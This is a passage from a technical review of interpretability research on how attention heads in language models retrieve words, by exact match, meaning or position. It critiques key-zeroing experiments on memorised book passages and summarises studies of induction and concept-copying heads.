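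The retrained model also became worse at literal matching. Its accuracy on prompts with repeated words fell from 100% to 87.4%. Related words now competed with the exact match, and Cheng and colleagues used key swaps to locate this competition. They gave the model prompts that contained the exact word from the query along with other words of the same category that had different labels. Replacing the keys of these competing records with keys from another category restored the model's ability to find the exact word. Putting the competing keys into prompts without such records caused the failure. Swapping the corresponding values had neither effect.

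This is strong evidence that this model matches by meaning. But Cheng and colleagues trained it to match by category, and it has only about 150,000 parameters, so we can infer little from this result about what large models normally do.

### Transplanting a query between lists

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found similar matching in a released Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One prompt listed objects and asked for the fruit. Another listed entirely different objects, including a fruit, and asked for the vehicle. When they copied the queries of certain heads from the end of the fruit prompt into the vehicle prompt, the model now favoured the fruit in the second list.

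The swap worked in 86.3% of cases for types of object. A keyword match can't easily explain this, because the second prompt contains neither the word "fruit" nor the fruit from the first list. Whatever the query represented, it matched a new word because of its meaning.

Position can't explain it either, because Sharma and colleagues took the queries before the rotary encoding and averaged them over versions of the first prompt with the answer at different places in the list. The transplant also didn't require an answer to copy, since it still worked in 80% of cases when the first list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model favour an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. There is no obvious reason why queries that represented particular words would add up in this way.

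Dinh and colleagues then kept the "fruit" query in place and swapped the fruit's key with the key of an unrelated object in the same list, leaving the values unchanged. The model now favoured the unrelated object in 432 of 552 cases (78%). The query still matched the fruit's key, but that key was now paired with the other object's value. This is the separation of matching from content that they were looking for, and the result is much easier to interpret because the swap moves attention to a specific wrong item.

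The heads were stringently selected, which limits how far the result generalises. Sharma and colleagues trained a mask to find the combination of heads whose transplanted queries most raised the intended item and suppressed the others. This selected 79 heads for the task, under 2% of the total. They tested these heads on 512 examples that the model could answer normally, and counted a success if the intended item was the most probable one in the list, even if a word outside the list was more probable.

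The model does depend on these heads, though. When the experimenters stopped the last token from reading the list through them, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked the same number of random heads. Transplanting the queries of 79 literal induction heads never made the model choose the intended item, so the category-matching heads are not simply the usual word-matching ones.

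The same heads were less successful with other kinds of question.

| Question | Transplants that worked |
|---|---|
| Which item belongs to this type of object? | 86.3% |
| Who has this profession? | 83.6% |
| Which landmark is in this country? | 57.6% |
| Who has this nationality? | 50.4% |
| Which word rhymes with this one? | 4.1% |

The figure for rhymes doesn't rule out heads that match sounds, since the mask selected heads for types of object. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that linked "gleam" with "dream" was matching sounds. The figures for landmarks and nationalities may partly reflect missing information in the keys, since these figures rose by about ten points when the prompt began with a passage that encouraged the model to recall relevant facts about each item.

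### When the match happens earlier

Putting the question before the list reduced the success rate of the transplants almost to zero. Sharma and colleagues suggest that, with this order, the model can check each item against the requested category as it processes the list and mark the one that fits, such as the only fruit, so that the last token only has to find the marked item. Someone who had tried only this order might instead have concluded that the queries don't represent categories.

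They tested this by planting the mark on the wrong item. In every layer, they replaced each item's internal vectors with vectors from another prompt that had the same list but a different question. They chose the questions so that only one item's vectors came from a prompt where that item was the right answer, and this item answered neither of the two questions in the main experiment. They also replaced the state at the end of the prompt with the state from a run with another question. When they made this last replacement in early or middle layers, the model consistently selected the item with the planted mark. In prompts with the question at the end, the mark had little influence.

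When a head attends to items with such a mark, the comparison with the question has already taken place at the items themselves, so the head is matching neither a word nor a category as it reads the list. Queries transplanted from a prompt with the question first into one with the question last still worked in 39.8% of cases, so the model seems to prepare both methods and rely mostly on one. An experiment that aims to find the match through the query should therefore put the question after the text.

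### Repeating the word that the query needs

Most of the objections to the CounterFact experiment no longer apply if the prompt contains the same word twice. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied hybrid models, in which only some layers use ordinary attention. They gave the models a dictionary of eight arbitrary pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. The donor prompt had the same dictionary but asked about a different word.

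In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer a little over halfway through the model finds the entry. Zeng and colleagues transplanted the output of the three-layer block just before it from the donor prompt into the other prompt, at the last position only. The model then gave the donor's value in 99% of cases, and attention moved to the donor's entry. Transplanting any other block's output had no effect. Transplanting the same block's output at the dictionary's positions also failed, which suggests that this block mainly prepares the query rather than the keys.

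The dictionary seems to require little more than the identity of its words. Zeng and colleagues replaced the first block's processing with a linear function of each token alone, and the model still answered every question correctly, though it became worse at predicting ordinary text. This is consistent with keyword matching but doesn't rule out matching by meaning, because a token's identity also determines its usual meaning. Telling the two apart would require questions that use synonyms of the dictionary's words.

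Their results also show why it's useful to measure attention as well as answers. When they removed the block that prepares the query, accuracy stayed at 100%, but the attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the right answer's lead over an alternative fell by about half. Accuracy alone would have made the block look unnecessary, because later attention layers found the entry instead.

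### Separating the word from its position

The donor and receiving prompts share a dictionary, so "mango" is in the fourth entry of both. The state that Zeng and colleagues moved could encode either "find mango" or "read the fourth entry", and the model would give the same answer in both cases.

Models sometimes appear to use the position. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) tested a model that processes images and text by asking it for the colour of an object identified by shape. The experimenters estimated the part of each object's keys that encodes its position in the image, and swapped this part between two objects. In the layers that look up the colour, the swap made the model report the other object's colour with 93% to 99% effectiveness. These layers appear to use a location that earlier layers worked out from the shape in the question. A key swap that redirects an answer therefore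 does not by itself show that the model matched a word or meaning.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed a swap in which each explanation predicts a different answer. In their example, the question in the donor story is where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and the fact in row 14 is that Alice is in the office. The question in the receiving story is about a pen. In that story, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall, and the fact about Bob is in row 14. The experimenters move the model's state at the last token from the donor story into the receiving story.

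| What the moved state contains | Answer it should favour |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The name "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | No preference for the hall |

The hall is a reference answer, included because a transplant can raise or lower the logits of all the places at once. The effect of the name is

(change in the logit of "garden") − (change in the logit of "hall")

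If the transplant raises "garden" by 3 logits, "kitchen" by 1 and "hall" by 0.5, the effect of the name is 2.5 and the effect of the row is 0.5. Kale and colleagues rotated the places through these roles so that a general preference for gardens would not be mistaken for a match with Alice.

They measured this in twelve models, mostly with arbitrary symbols and numbers in place of names and rooms. They looked most closely at three hybrids, using the state that enters the attention layer where most of the answer forms. When they moved Alice to a different place in the receiving story, the favoured answer changed to match, and her new place ranked first among seven candidates in 67% to 86% of cases, compared with 14% expected by chance. When they put her fact in a different row from the donor's, her place ranked first in only 28% to 39% of cases, so the state also carried some information about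 the row.

To separate these influences further, they used donor states that shared only one thing with the usual donor. States that shared only the name more than tripled the odds of Alice's place over the other candidates. States that shared only the row, or only the finished answer, reduced those odds. The name was therefore the main influence, and the row had a smaller one.

Kale and colleagues also checked that the attention heads were performing a lookup in the receiving story. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the donor run, most of the preference for the garden disappeared, so the heads had to read the receiving story to find Alice. The question about the ball doesn't contain Alice's name, so comparing its words with the text would miss this match. But an earlier step has made her name available to the query, which can then match the name in the fact about her.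 Because both stories use the same name, a head that matches the word "Alice" and a head that matches the person would produce the same results.

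## Disabling the keys of suspected keywords

In their second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tested the keywords-as-cues hypothesis itself, using passages from books that the models had memorised. They left a prompt's words unchanged but set the keys of selected words to zero in a few attention heads.

The passages came from 13 books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Frankenstein* and *Moby-Dick*. Each book has its own characters, places and plot, which should make its keywords easy to recognise. Dinh and colleagues made three lists of 20 keywords per book:

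- For the first, they asked the OpenAI model GPT-4o for short names and expressions that were distinctive of the text.
- For the second, they used LXT, a method that traces a model's output back through its layers and gives each input token a share of the credit.
- For the third, they found where in the model's heads the keys had the largest values for GPT-4o's keywords, then ranked the book's words by their key values there. This list therefore depends partly on the first.

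The lists for *Alice* in Llama 2 7B look very different:

| Source | Some of the 20 keywords |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | alice, white rabbit, orange marmalade, latitude, duchess, mock turtle |
| LXT | alice, be, had, in, her, said, barrowful |
| Key values | alice, dormouse, caterpillar, hastily, angrily, melancholy, rabbit |

As a control, Dinh and colleagues zeroed the keys of an equal number of random words that were not on the list. They used two measures of recall: ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the true continuation that the model reproduces in the right order, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the model's continuation with that of the true one. To test whether the model could still write normally, they measured perplexity, repetition, and MAUVE, which compares the model's writing with human writing. Repetition is one minus the share of word sequences that are distinct.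 For example, "the cat the cat the cat" contains five two-word sequences but only two distinct ones, so its repetition rate is 0.6.

### Results in seven models

Dinh and colleagues show the results in charts and describe the drops in words. They altered the heads whose keys responded most strongly to keywords, except in OLMo 2, where they altered every head in every layer.

| Model | Heads altered | Passages (books) | Effect on recall, compared with random words |
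|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 317 (5) | No clear difference |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 2,049 (7) | No clear difference |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2,873 (12) | Larger drop |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 261 (5) | Larger drop |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 425 (5) | Larger drop |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 | 240 (4) | Larger drop |
| OLMo 2 13B | All | 2,051 (7) | Sharp drop, while random words had little effect |

They attribute the Llama 2 results to the models' vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1's. A smaller vocabulary splits more names into pieces, which could make a keyword harder to isolate. But this explanation came after the results, and they could test it by comparing one-token keywords with longer ones in the same model. The chosen heads may also contribute little to recall. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and a head whose keys have large values for keywords isn't necessarily important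 to the model's output.

The OLMo 2 result is the strongest evidence in the experiment. Zeroing the keys of random words in every head did little, so zeroing a few keys doesn't by itself ruin a model's output. But the result doesn't establish that OLMo 2 relies almost exclusively on keywords to retrieve memories, as Dinh and colleagues conclude. Zeroing the keywords' keys in every head disrupts everything the model does with those words, including assembling names from pieces and copying them into the continuation. They also don't report results for zeroing keys in only a few heads of OLMo 2, or in all heads of the other models. The difference between OLMo 2 and the others may therefore come from the number of heads altered rather than from how the models remember.

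When the "first attention head" ranked near the top, Dinh and colleagues replaced it with the next one, citing earlier work that describes the replaced head as an induction head. Induction heads match repeated words, so this rule could also exclude one of the heads most relevant to the hypothesis.

### A zeroed key can still attract attention

Dinh and colleagues describe setting a keyword's key to zero as equivalent to stopping every word from attending to it. But a key of zeros gives a score of 0 with every query, and the softmax still turns that score into a positive attention weight. Zeroing the key can therefore lower or raise the attention on the keyword, depending on its original score.

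Suppose the first token is an attention sink with a score of 4, two other words score −2 each, and the word being tested scores 2. The exponentials of the four scores add up to 62.26, and the tested word contributes 7.39 of that, so it gets 11.9% of the attention. Setting its key to zero reduces its share to 1.8%. But if the word's original score had been −2, the same change would raise its share from 0.25% to 1.8%.

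| Original score of the word | Original weight | Weight with the key at zero | Weight with attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0 |
| −2 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 0 |

Negative scores seem to be common. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-Filters* that a head's queries tend to share one direction, so a key's average score is roughly its component in that direction multiplied by a positive constant. In the vast majority of heads, this component was negative on average. Zeroing the key of an ordinary word in a typical head therefore probably *increases* attention to that word.

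A keyword could be an exception, particularly in a head that searches for it, but choosing words by the size of their keys doesn't make an exception more likely. *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) reports that keys with a smaller overall length often get more attention. Some of that pattern comes from tokens such as full stops and the marker at the start of a text, so it may not hold among content words. Still, Dinh and colleagues could have selected words that were getting little attention. Zeroing their keys would then disrupt recall by drawing attention to those words, even though the model had not used them as cues. Reporting the attention weights before and after the change would show whether this happened.

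An experimenter can block attention completely by setting the score to minus infinity before softmax. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token to chosen words in every head, across nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 (48 layers) and five in GPT-J (28 layers).

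Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned by", reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect was concentrated in earlier layers. So the right answer depends both on the subject, which is an obvious keyword, and on ordinary words that describe the relation. The experiment also locates the effect in particular layers, which altering every head in OLMo 2 could not do.

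If another token has already attended to "Beats Music", the last token can get the information from that token despite the blocking. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model can do without a word.

### Disabling a position removes more than a word

Both methods act on a position, which by the middle layers holds information about more than its own word. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the end of a subject into the 50 vocabulary tokens that scored highest. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". After removing common words, they calculated the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. When they used only the average of the subject's initial embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

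A head that attends to "Iron Man" could be matching on something related to Marvel. If disabling that position makes the answer worse, the answer depended on something stored there, but that may not be the keyword itself. An experimenter could test whether the keyword matters by replacing only the part of the key that represents the word.

The opposite problem arises with an induction head. In the earlier "Anna Oslo" example, zeroing the key at the first "Anna" would leave the match intact, because the key that represents "Anna" is at the next token, "Oslo". The experimenter would have to zero that key instead. Dinh and colleagues zeroed keys at the keywords themselves, so their method could miss the clearest known form of keyword matching.

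### Why function words did the most damage

Disabling the keys of the words on LXT's list reduced recall more than using either of the other two lists, even though LXT's list was mostly function words such as "be", "had" and "in". This is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis about salient words.

Dinh and colleagues reply that LXT's list damaged the text in general. It made the models' writing much more repetitive and less like human writing than the other lists did. Their method alters every occurrence of each listed word, so a list of common words changes many more keys. They conclude that LXT finds tokens that help predict the output but doesn't reliably pick out words specific to the content.

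The number of altered keys clearly matters. If LXT's words make up 15% of a 512-token prompt, the method zeroes about 77 keys, compared with perhaps ten for a list of names. Differences in this number also complicate the comparison between the other two lists. GPT-4o's list for *Alice* includes "daisies", "orange marmalade" and "latitude", all from the opening pages, so many later passages contain few of its words. The list based on key values reduced recall more than GPT-4o's did, perhaps only because its words occur more often. Zeroing the same number of keys for each list would make the comparison fairer.

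The matched control doesn't fully support their reply either. Disabling the keys of LXT's words also reduced recall more than disabling those of random words in every model family except Llama 2. If the control altered as many keys as LXT's list did, the number of altered keys can't explain this difference. Some unremarkable words would then matter more than others for recall, contrary to the idea that the cues are salient.

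Repetitive writing is also weaker evidence of general damage than it seems. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on a mixture of web text and Gutenberg books, controlling how often they repeated each passage. When these models failed to recall a passage, they often produced repetitive text, although no one had disabled any part of them. A failure of recall may therefore cause the repetition that Dinh and colleagues treat as a side effect. Failed recall doesn't always lead to repetition, since a model that Xu and colleagues trained only on books lost its verbatim recall in some conditions but still wrote coherently.

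Zeroing the keys of the same words in texts that the model hasn't memorised could settle this. If the model's writing also becomes repetitive there, the intervention is damaging its general ability to write. If it doesn't, the repetition in the original experiment probably came from failed recall.

### What the random words left uncontrolled

The random words matched the keywords in number, but Dinh and colleagues don't mention matching them for frequency, length or position. A difference in any of these could make keywords seem to matter more than other words.

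Frequency is probably the most important difference between the keywords and the randomly drawn control words. A random draw from a novel mostly produces common words. If the experimenter zeroes the key of one "the" out of 25, the model can still attend to the other 24, but when "Alice" is on the keyword list, every "Alice" in the passage loses its key. A better control for "Dormouse" would be another rare word that occurs equally often in the passage, with every copy disabled.

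Keyword length matters because the tokenizer may split a long name into several tokens. If each randomly chosen control is a single token, disabling a three-token keyword changes three times as many keys as disabling a control. Dinh and colleagues call the controls both "tokens" and "words", so it is unclear how they counted them.

Position affects recall too. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) replaced individual tokens among the 50 before a continuation and found that, on average, changes closer to the continuation had more effect. Control words should therefore be as far from the end of the prompt as the suspected keywords. They should also not include the first token. In the earlier example, where that token is the sink, zeroing its key would raise the other word's attention from 11.9% to 85%.

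The passages also overlap heavily. A new passage begins every 30 tokens, but each prompt is 512 tokens long, so neighbouring prompts share 482 tokens, or 94%. Their 40-token continuations share ten tokens. *Alice* supplied 811 passages for Llama 3.1. If these formed one unbroken run, they would cover about 24,850 tokens, enough for only 45 passages without overlap. Neighbouring passages will tend to give similar results, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent passages would. Comparing averages across books would be safer, though only four books are available for GPT-NeoX. The books also differ between models because Dinh and colleagues could test each model only on passages it had memorised.

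### Neurons that may respond to any word

Dinh and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that respond to keywords, where a neuron is one coordinate of one head's key. For each book, they ranked neurons by their average value on GPT-4o's keywords and scored them 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They then averaged each neuron's scores across books. In every model, one neuron scored far above the rest. The researchers interpret this as strong evidence that the neuron encodes memory in the form of keywords.

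The ranking uses only keywords, so it can't show that a neuron responds more strongly to them than to other words. In research on compressing models, *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes very large key values that persist across tokens in a few fixed coordinates. *OScaR* (2026) notes that these outliers occur mainly in queries and keys and much less in values. Such a coordinate would rank first for almost any list of words. It would also rank first in several books, so finding the same neuron in each doesn't confirm that it responds specifically to keywords.

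These coordinates are not completely constant. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found that some tokens have very small values in them, so an outlier coordinate could still separate some kinds of token from others. Comparing each neuron's average on keywords with its average on equally rare words from outside the list would show whether it distinguishes keywords. Suppose neuron A averages 20 on keywords and 19.5 on the other words, while neuron B averages 3 and 0.5. Dinh and colleagues' ranking would place A above B, although B distinguishes keywords far better.

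Even a neuron that does distinguish keywords may have little influence on attention, because a key affects attention scores only through its dot product with a query. Doubling a pair of coordinates in every key and halving the same pair in every query would leave all the scores unchanged, even with rotary encoding, so the size of a key coordinate alone doesn't measure its importance.

An outlier neuron might even produce a convincing list of keywords. Dinh and colleagues score a word by adding the key values of its pieces, then averaging over its occurrences in a passage. If a neuron gives every token a value near 20, a three-piece word scores about 60 and a one-piece word about 20, which moves long or rare words to the top. The words on their list for *Alice* average 7.25 letters, compared with 4 for LXT's list. Words such as "hastily" and "timidly" are also fairly long but do little to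 identify the book. This doesn't prove that length produced the list, since names and descriptive words are usually longer than function words. Averaging over a word's pieces instead of adding them would show how much the ranking depends on the number of pieces.

Dinh and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which can find "rabbit" but can't treat "white rabbit" as one keyword. They also describe the choice of neurons and the number of keywords as largely arbitrary.

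### What starts a memorised passage

The unlearning experiment that Dinh and colleagues cite as support comes from *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to build a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The model's predictions for the text with these substitutes helped supply new target words. They then trained the model to predict those targets when it read the original text, which still contained the keywords.

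Given the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the retrained model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon". The prompt still contained the name, but training had changed how the model continued from it. This is evidence that the names were linked to the rest of the story, but it doesn't show that attention heads need the names to retrieve it. The original model could also recall details without them. Given a sentence about someone whose forehead scar began to burn on the way to the great hall, it supplied "Hogwarts", though "scar" and "great hall" may have served as cues instead.

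The retraining also seems to have left some memories in place. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had apparently unlearned Harry Potter still gave facts about him when asked in Russian. The English wording may have stopped working as a cue while the knowledge remained, which fits the distinction between a cue and a memory. But the Russian question was a completely different string of tokens, so the knowledge didn't depend on one particular wording.

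Stoehr and colleagues provide better evidence that unusual words are important. They studied 442 paragraphs for which a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, could reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly after reading the first 50. In one newsletter sign-up message, replacing "email" with a random token made the model's first error come 45 tokens earlier, although "email" was about 20 tokens before the continuation. One head in layer 1 attended more to rare tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Its attention correlated at −0.97 with token frequency in the training data.

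Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use this to look up the rest. This resembles the keywords-as-cues hypothesis, but a head could attend to rare words without matching a word in the query to the same word in a key, by giving every rare word a high score whatever the current token is. Their patching tests also pointed to other components, so the head they studied can't be the whole mechanism.

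*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that translation models also have a head in their first layer that attends to rare words. In models trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest token 66% of the time when a sentence contained a sufficiently uncommon word. Such heads are therefore not unique to recall and may help with language in general. Since Dinh and colleagues didn't match their controls for word frequency, the damage from disabling keywords could partly reflect the loss of rare words, whether or not those words identify a book.

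Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a less direct relation between a prompt and the text that follows it. They continued training Pythia models on data with new passages inserted, so they knew what the models had memorised. Then they replaced the residual stream at one position and layer of the prompt with a vector from random text. If this changed the next memorised token, that token depended on the information they had removed.

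Only some tokens depended on the prompt in this way. Others, such as a closing bracket after an opening one, depended on nearby grammar. A model that had never seen the inserted passages correctly predicted about a quarter of their memorised tokens. A model may therefore need a cue at a few points in a continuation and predict the rest as it would in ordinary text.

Most of the tokens that did depend on the prompt used information from the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the triggers are abstract states spread across several tokens, not individual words. Their results also partly support the rival view, because passages without clear structure depended more on rare tokens. Because they replaced one position at a time, they could also have missed a keyword that occurred more than once. If a prompt contains "Alice" five times, replacing one occurrence may have no effect even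 if the model needs at least one.

Another experiment suggests that starting recall and continuing it should be measured separately. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) shortened memorised Wikipedia passages until GPT-Neo 125M no longer followed the original text. They then identified the sets of connections that influenced whether the model returned to that text. The sets that could start a memorised continuation could also keep it going, but others could only keep it going.

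The choice that separates the two paths can be very small. In one example, after reading that a person was a South Korean fencer, the model preferred "who" to the full stop in the memorised text. Dinh and colleagues score 40 tokens together, so a keyword that matters only for the first token can look as important as one the model needs throughout. Recording where the first error occurs would help distinguish these cases. Feeding the model the correct first few tokens would then show whether it can continue without the keyword.

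Xu and colleagues found that short prompts triggered recall best when taken from the start of a training sequence, and were much less effective when taken from further in. Given the first 50 tokens, their largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 sequences it had been trained on 128 times. Removing the special token that marks the start of a document made almost no difference at that position, so the opening words were enough. The presence of distinctive words can't explain this effect, because later parts of a book contain them too.

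Huang and colleagues also tested whether recall required the exact wording of a prompt. They applied three unlearning methods to passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised, then replaced words in the prompts, one at a time, with words of similar meaning. With the original prompts, the models reproduced an average of 19, 23 and 4 tokens after the three methods. With the best of the altered prompts, they reproduced 31, 34 and 11. The comparison favours the altered prompts because their figures come from the best of many attempts. Every altered prompt also kept most of the original words. Still, changing a word sometimes led a model to reproduce memorised text that the original prompt no longer triggered.

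## Changing the words while keeping the meaning

Zeroing a key or swapping a vector can put a model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Rewording the prompt avoids this problem.

The difficulty is that replacing a word usually changes several things at once.

| Change to the prompt | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "physician" becomes "doctor" | Language, grammar, word order | How common the word is, its number of tokens, its exact shade of meaning |
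| Translation: "physician" becomes "médecin" | Meaning, word order | Number of tokens, and whether the word fits the language around it |
| Nonsense: "physician" becomes "blicket" in both places | The repetition, word order | The word loses its meaning, and the model may never have seen it in training |
| Reordering: the records trade places | Every word and every pairing | Distances, and which record comes first or last |

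An experimenter can cancel some of these differences by using both words in both places. Suppose a head gives these scores, all at the same distance:

| Word in the question | "Physician" in the text | "Doctor" in the text | Unrelated word in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctor | 3 | 6 | 1 |

In the first row, an exact match appears to add nothing, while in the second it appears to add 3 points. The rows differ because this head tends to give "doctor" higher scores than "physician", and averaging the rows removes that difference. The exact repeats average 5.5 and the synonym pairs average 4, so an exact match adds 1.5 points. A related meaning adds 3 points, the difference between 4 and the score for an unrelated word. This head therefore responds to both exact matches and related meanings, but more to meaning.

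Tokenizers limit the choice of words. When Feucht and colleagues tested translation, they excluded pairs of words that begin with the same token, because a model could get that token right by copying. They took their nonsense text from shuffled documents instead of the whole vocabulary, which includes tokens that a model has hardly seen in training. To replace the answer letters in a multiple-choice question with numbers, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, also had to change the punctuation and wording, because the tokenizer would have merged a number and its brackets into a single token.

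### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Feucht and colleagues used nonsense and translation together to look for two kinds of induction head. The idea came from research on reading, which describes one route from letters to sounds and another from letters directly to meaning. They cite a 1966 case in which a patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still access the meanings of words but not their spelling or sound.

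To find heads that copy single tokens, they built prompts from a string of random tokens, a random target token, and then the string again. A model that copies will predict the target next. They replaced everything before the second copy of the string with other random tokens, so there was nothing left to copy. Then they restored one head's output from the intact prompt at the last position. The head's token-copying score is the average of

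P(target with the head restored) − P(target without it)

The concept-copying score uses a target of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt ends in "w", and the experimenters restore the head's output one position earlier, at the last random token. They then measure how much this raises the probability of "ax". A head that can promote "ax" before the model reaches the second "w" is probably carrying the whole word. The targets are 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, such as people's names.

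They calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Few heads ranked near the top on both. The two scores had a negative correlation in three of the models and none in Llama-3-8B. Concept heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

The effects of single heads were small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. To check whether such heads carry words or just any run of tokens, the experimenters also measured the effect on the second token of a random target. The largest effect there was at most a third as large in every model, although in Llama-2-7B the comparison depends on that one exceptional head.

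The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". To measure this across all heads, the researchers weighted attention by the length of the value vectors. Token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept-copying scores correlated with attention to the end of the next word (0.44). Some heads did both, including one of the top three token heads in Llama-2-7B, which also attended to "ane".

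### Disabling each kind of head

If the two kinds of head do different jobs, disabling them should cause different failures. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten items, followed by a second list that broke off after "10.", so that the model had to supply the last item. The second list repeated the first or changed each item in the same way, for example by translating it into English. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

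| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate into English | Little change | Large drop |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Change words to capitals | Little change | Little change |

This pattern is a double dissociation: each kind of damage destroys a different ability and leaves the other intact. It is good evidence for two mechanisms, because if translation were just harder, any damage should have hurt it first. The model could still copy English words after either kind of damage, presumably because either mechanism can do it.

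The separation was less clean in the other models. Llama-3-8B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but seemed to use both kinds of head to capitalise words. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also made it worse at copying nonsense, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B also made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words, which a token head can also copy whole.

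Disabling the top 32 token heads changed how the models copied longer text. Llama-2-7B, given a sentence twice and left to repeat it, produced a paraphrase that turned "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines", dropped "not without pleasure" and rearranged the rest, but kept the "opalescent light". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a different form that did the same thing, while the other models' rewrites changed what the code did. Pythia's paraphrase of the sentence lost most of the content, but the model kept much more of it with 16 heads disabled and a longer opening supplied. These are single examples, and the experimenters chose to disable 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying.

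The outputs of concept heads can also carry a word's meaning without determining the language it is expressed in. The experimenters ran one prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and another that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from the first prompt to the second, Llama-2-7B tended to output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

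All of this concerns the OV circuit and doesn't show how the heads find the word to copy. In the scoring prompts, the same random tokens come before the target both times, so a head could find the target by matching those tokens exactly. In the list tasks, "10." appears in both lists, so a head could find "saumons" (salmon) by keyword matching on the number, then copy the word's meaning.

Testing whether a head matches by meaning requires a prompt where the match crosses languages but the retrieved word needs no translation. Given "chiens Oslo flocon Rome dogs", a head would have to connect "dogs" with "chiens" to retrieve "Oslo", but could copy "Oslo" literally. Disabling token heads and concept heads on such prompts would show whether either kind is necessary for matching by meaning. The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 and the transplanted "fruit" queries are better evidence on this point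 because those experiments examined the queries and keys.

### Finding a record by name or by place

Reordering a list tests whether a model finds a record by a word in it or by its place. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, combined reordering with a swap. In their example, each prompt lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

| | Receiving prompt | Donor prompt |
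|---|---|---|
| First record | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second record | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third record | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth record | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Person in the question | Tim | Ann |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues moved the residual stream at the last token from the donor prompt to the receiving one, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. If this state encodes "second record", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the receiving prompt. If it contains a pointer to the donor's answer, the model should answer "pie". They call these three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, in that order. An answer of "tea" would mean that the swap had no effect.

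Earlier studies with two or three records had found mainly the positional mechanism. With 20 records, the model Gemma 2 2B relied on position almost exclusively at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers came from records close to the right place, as if the positional signal were imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there, and each pointed to a single record. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

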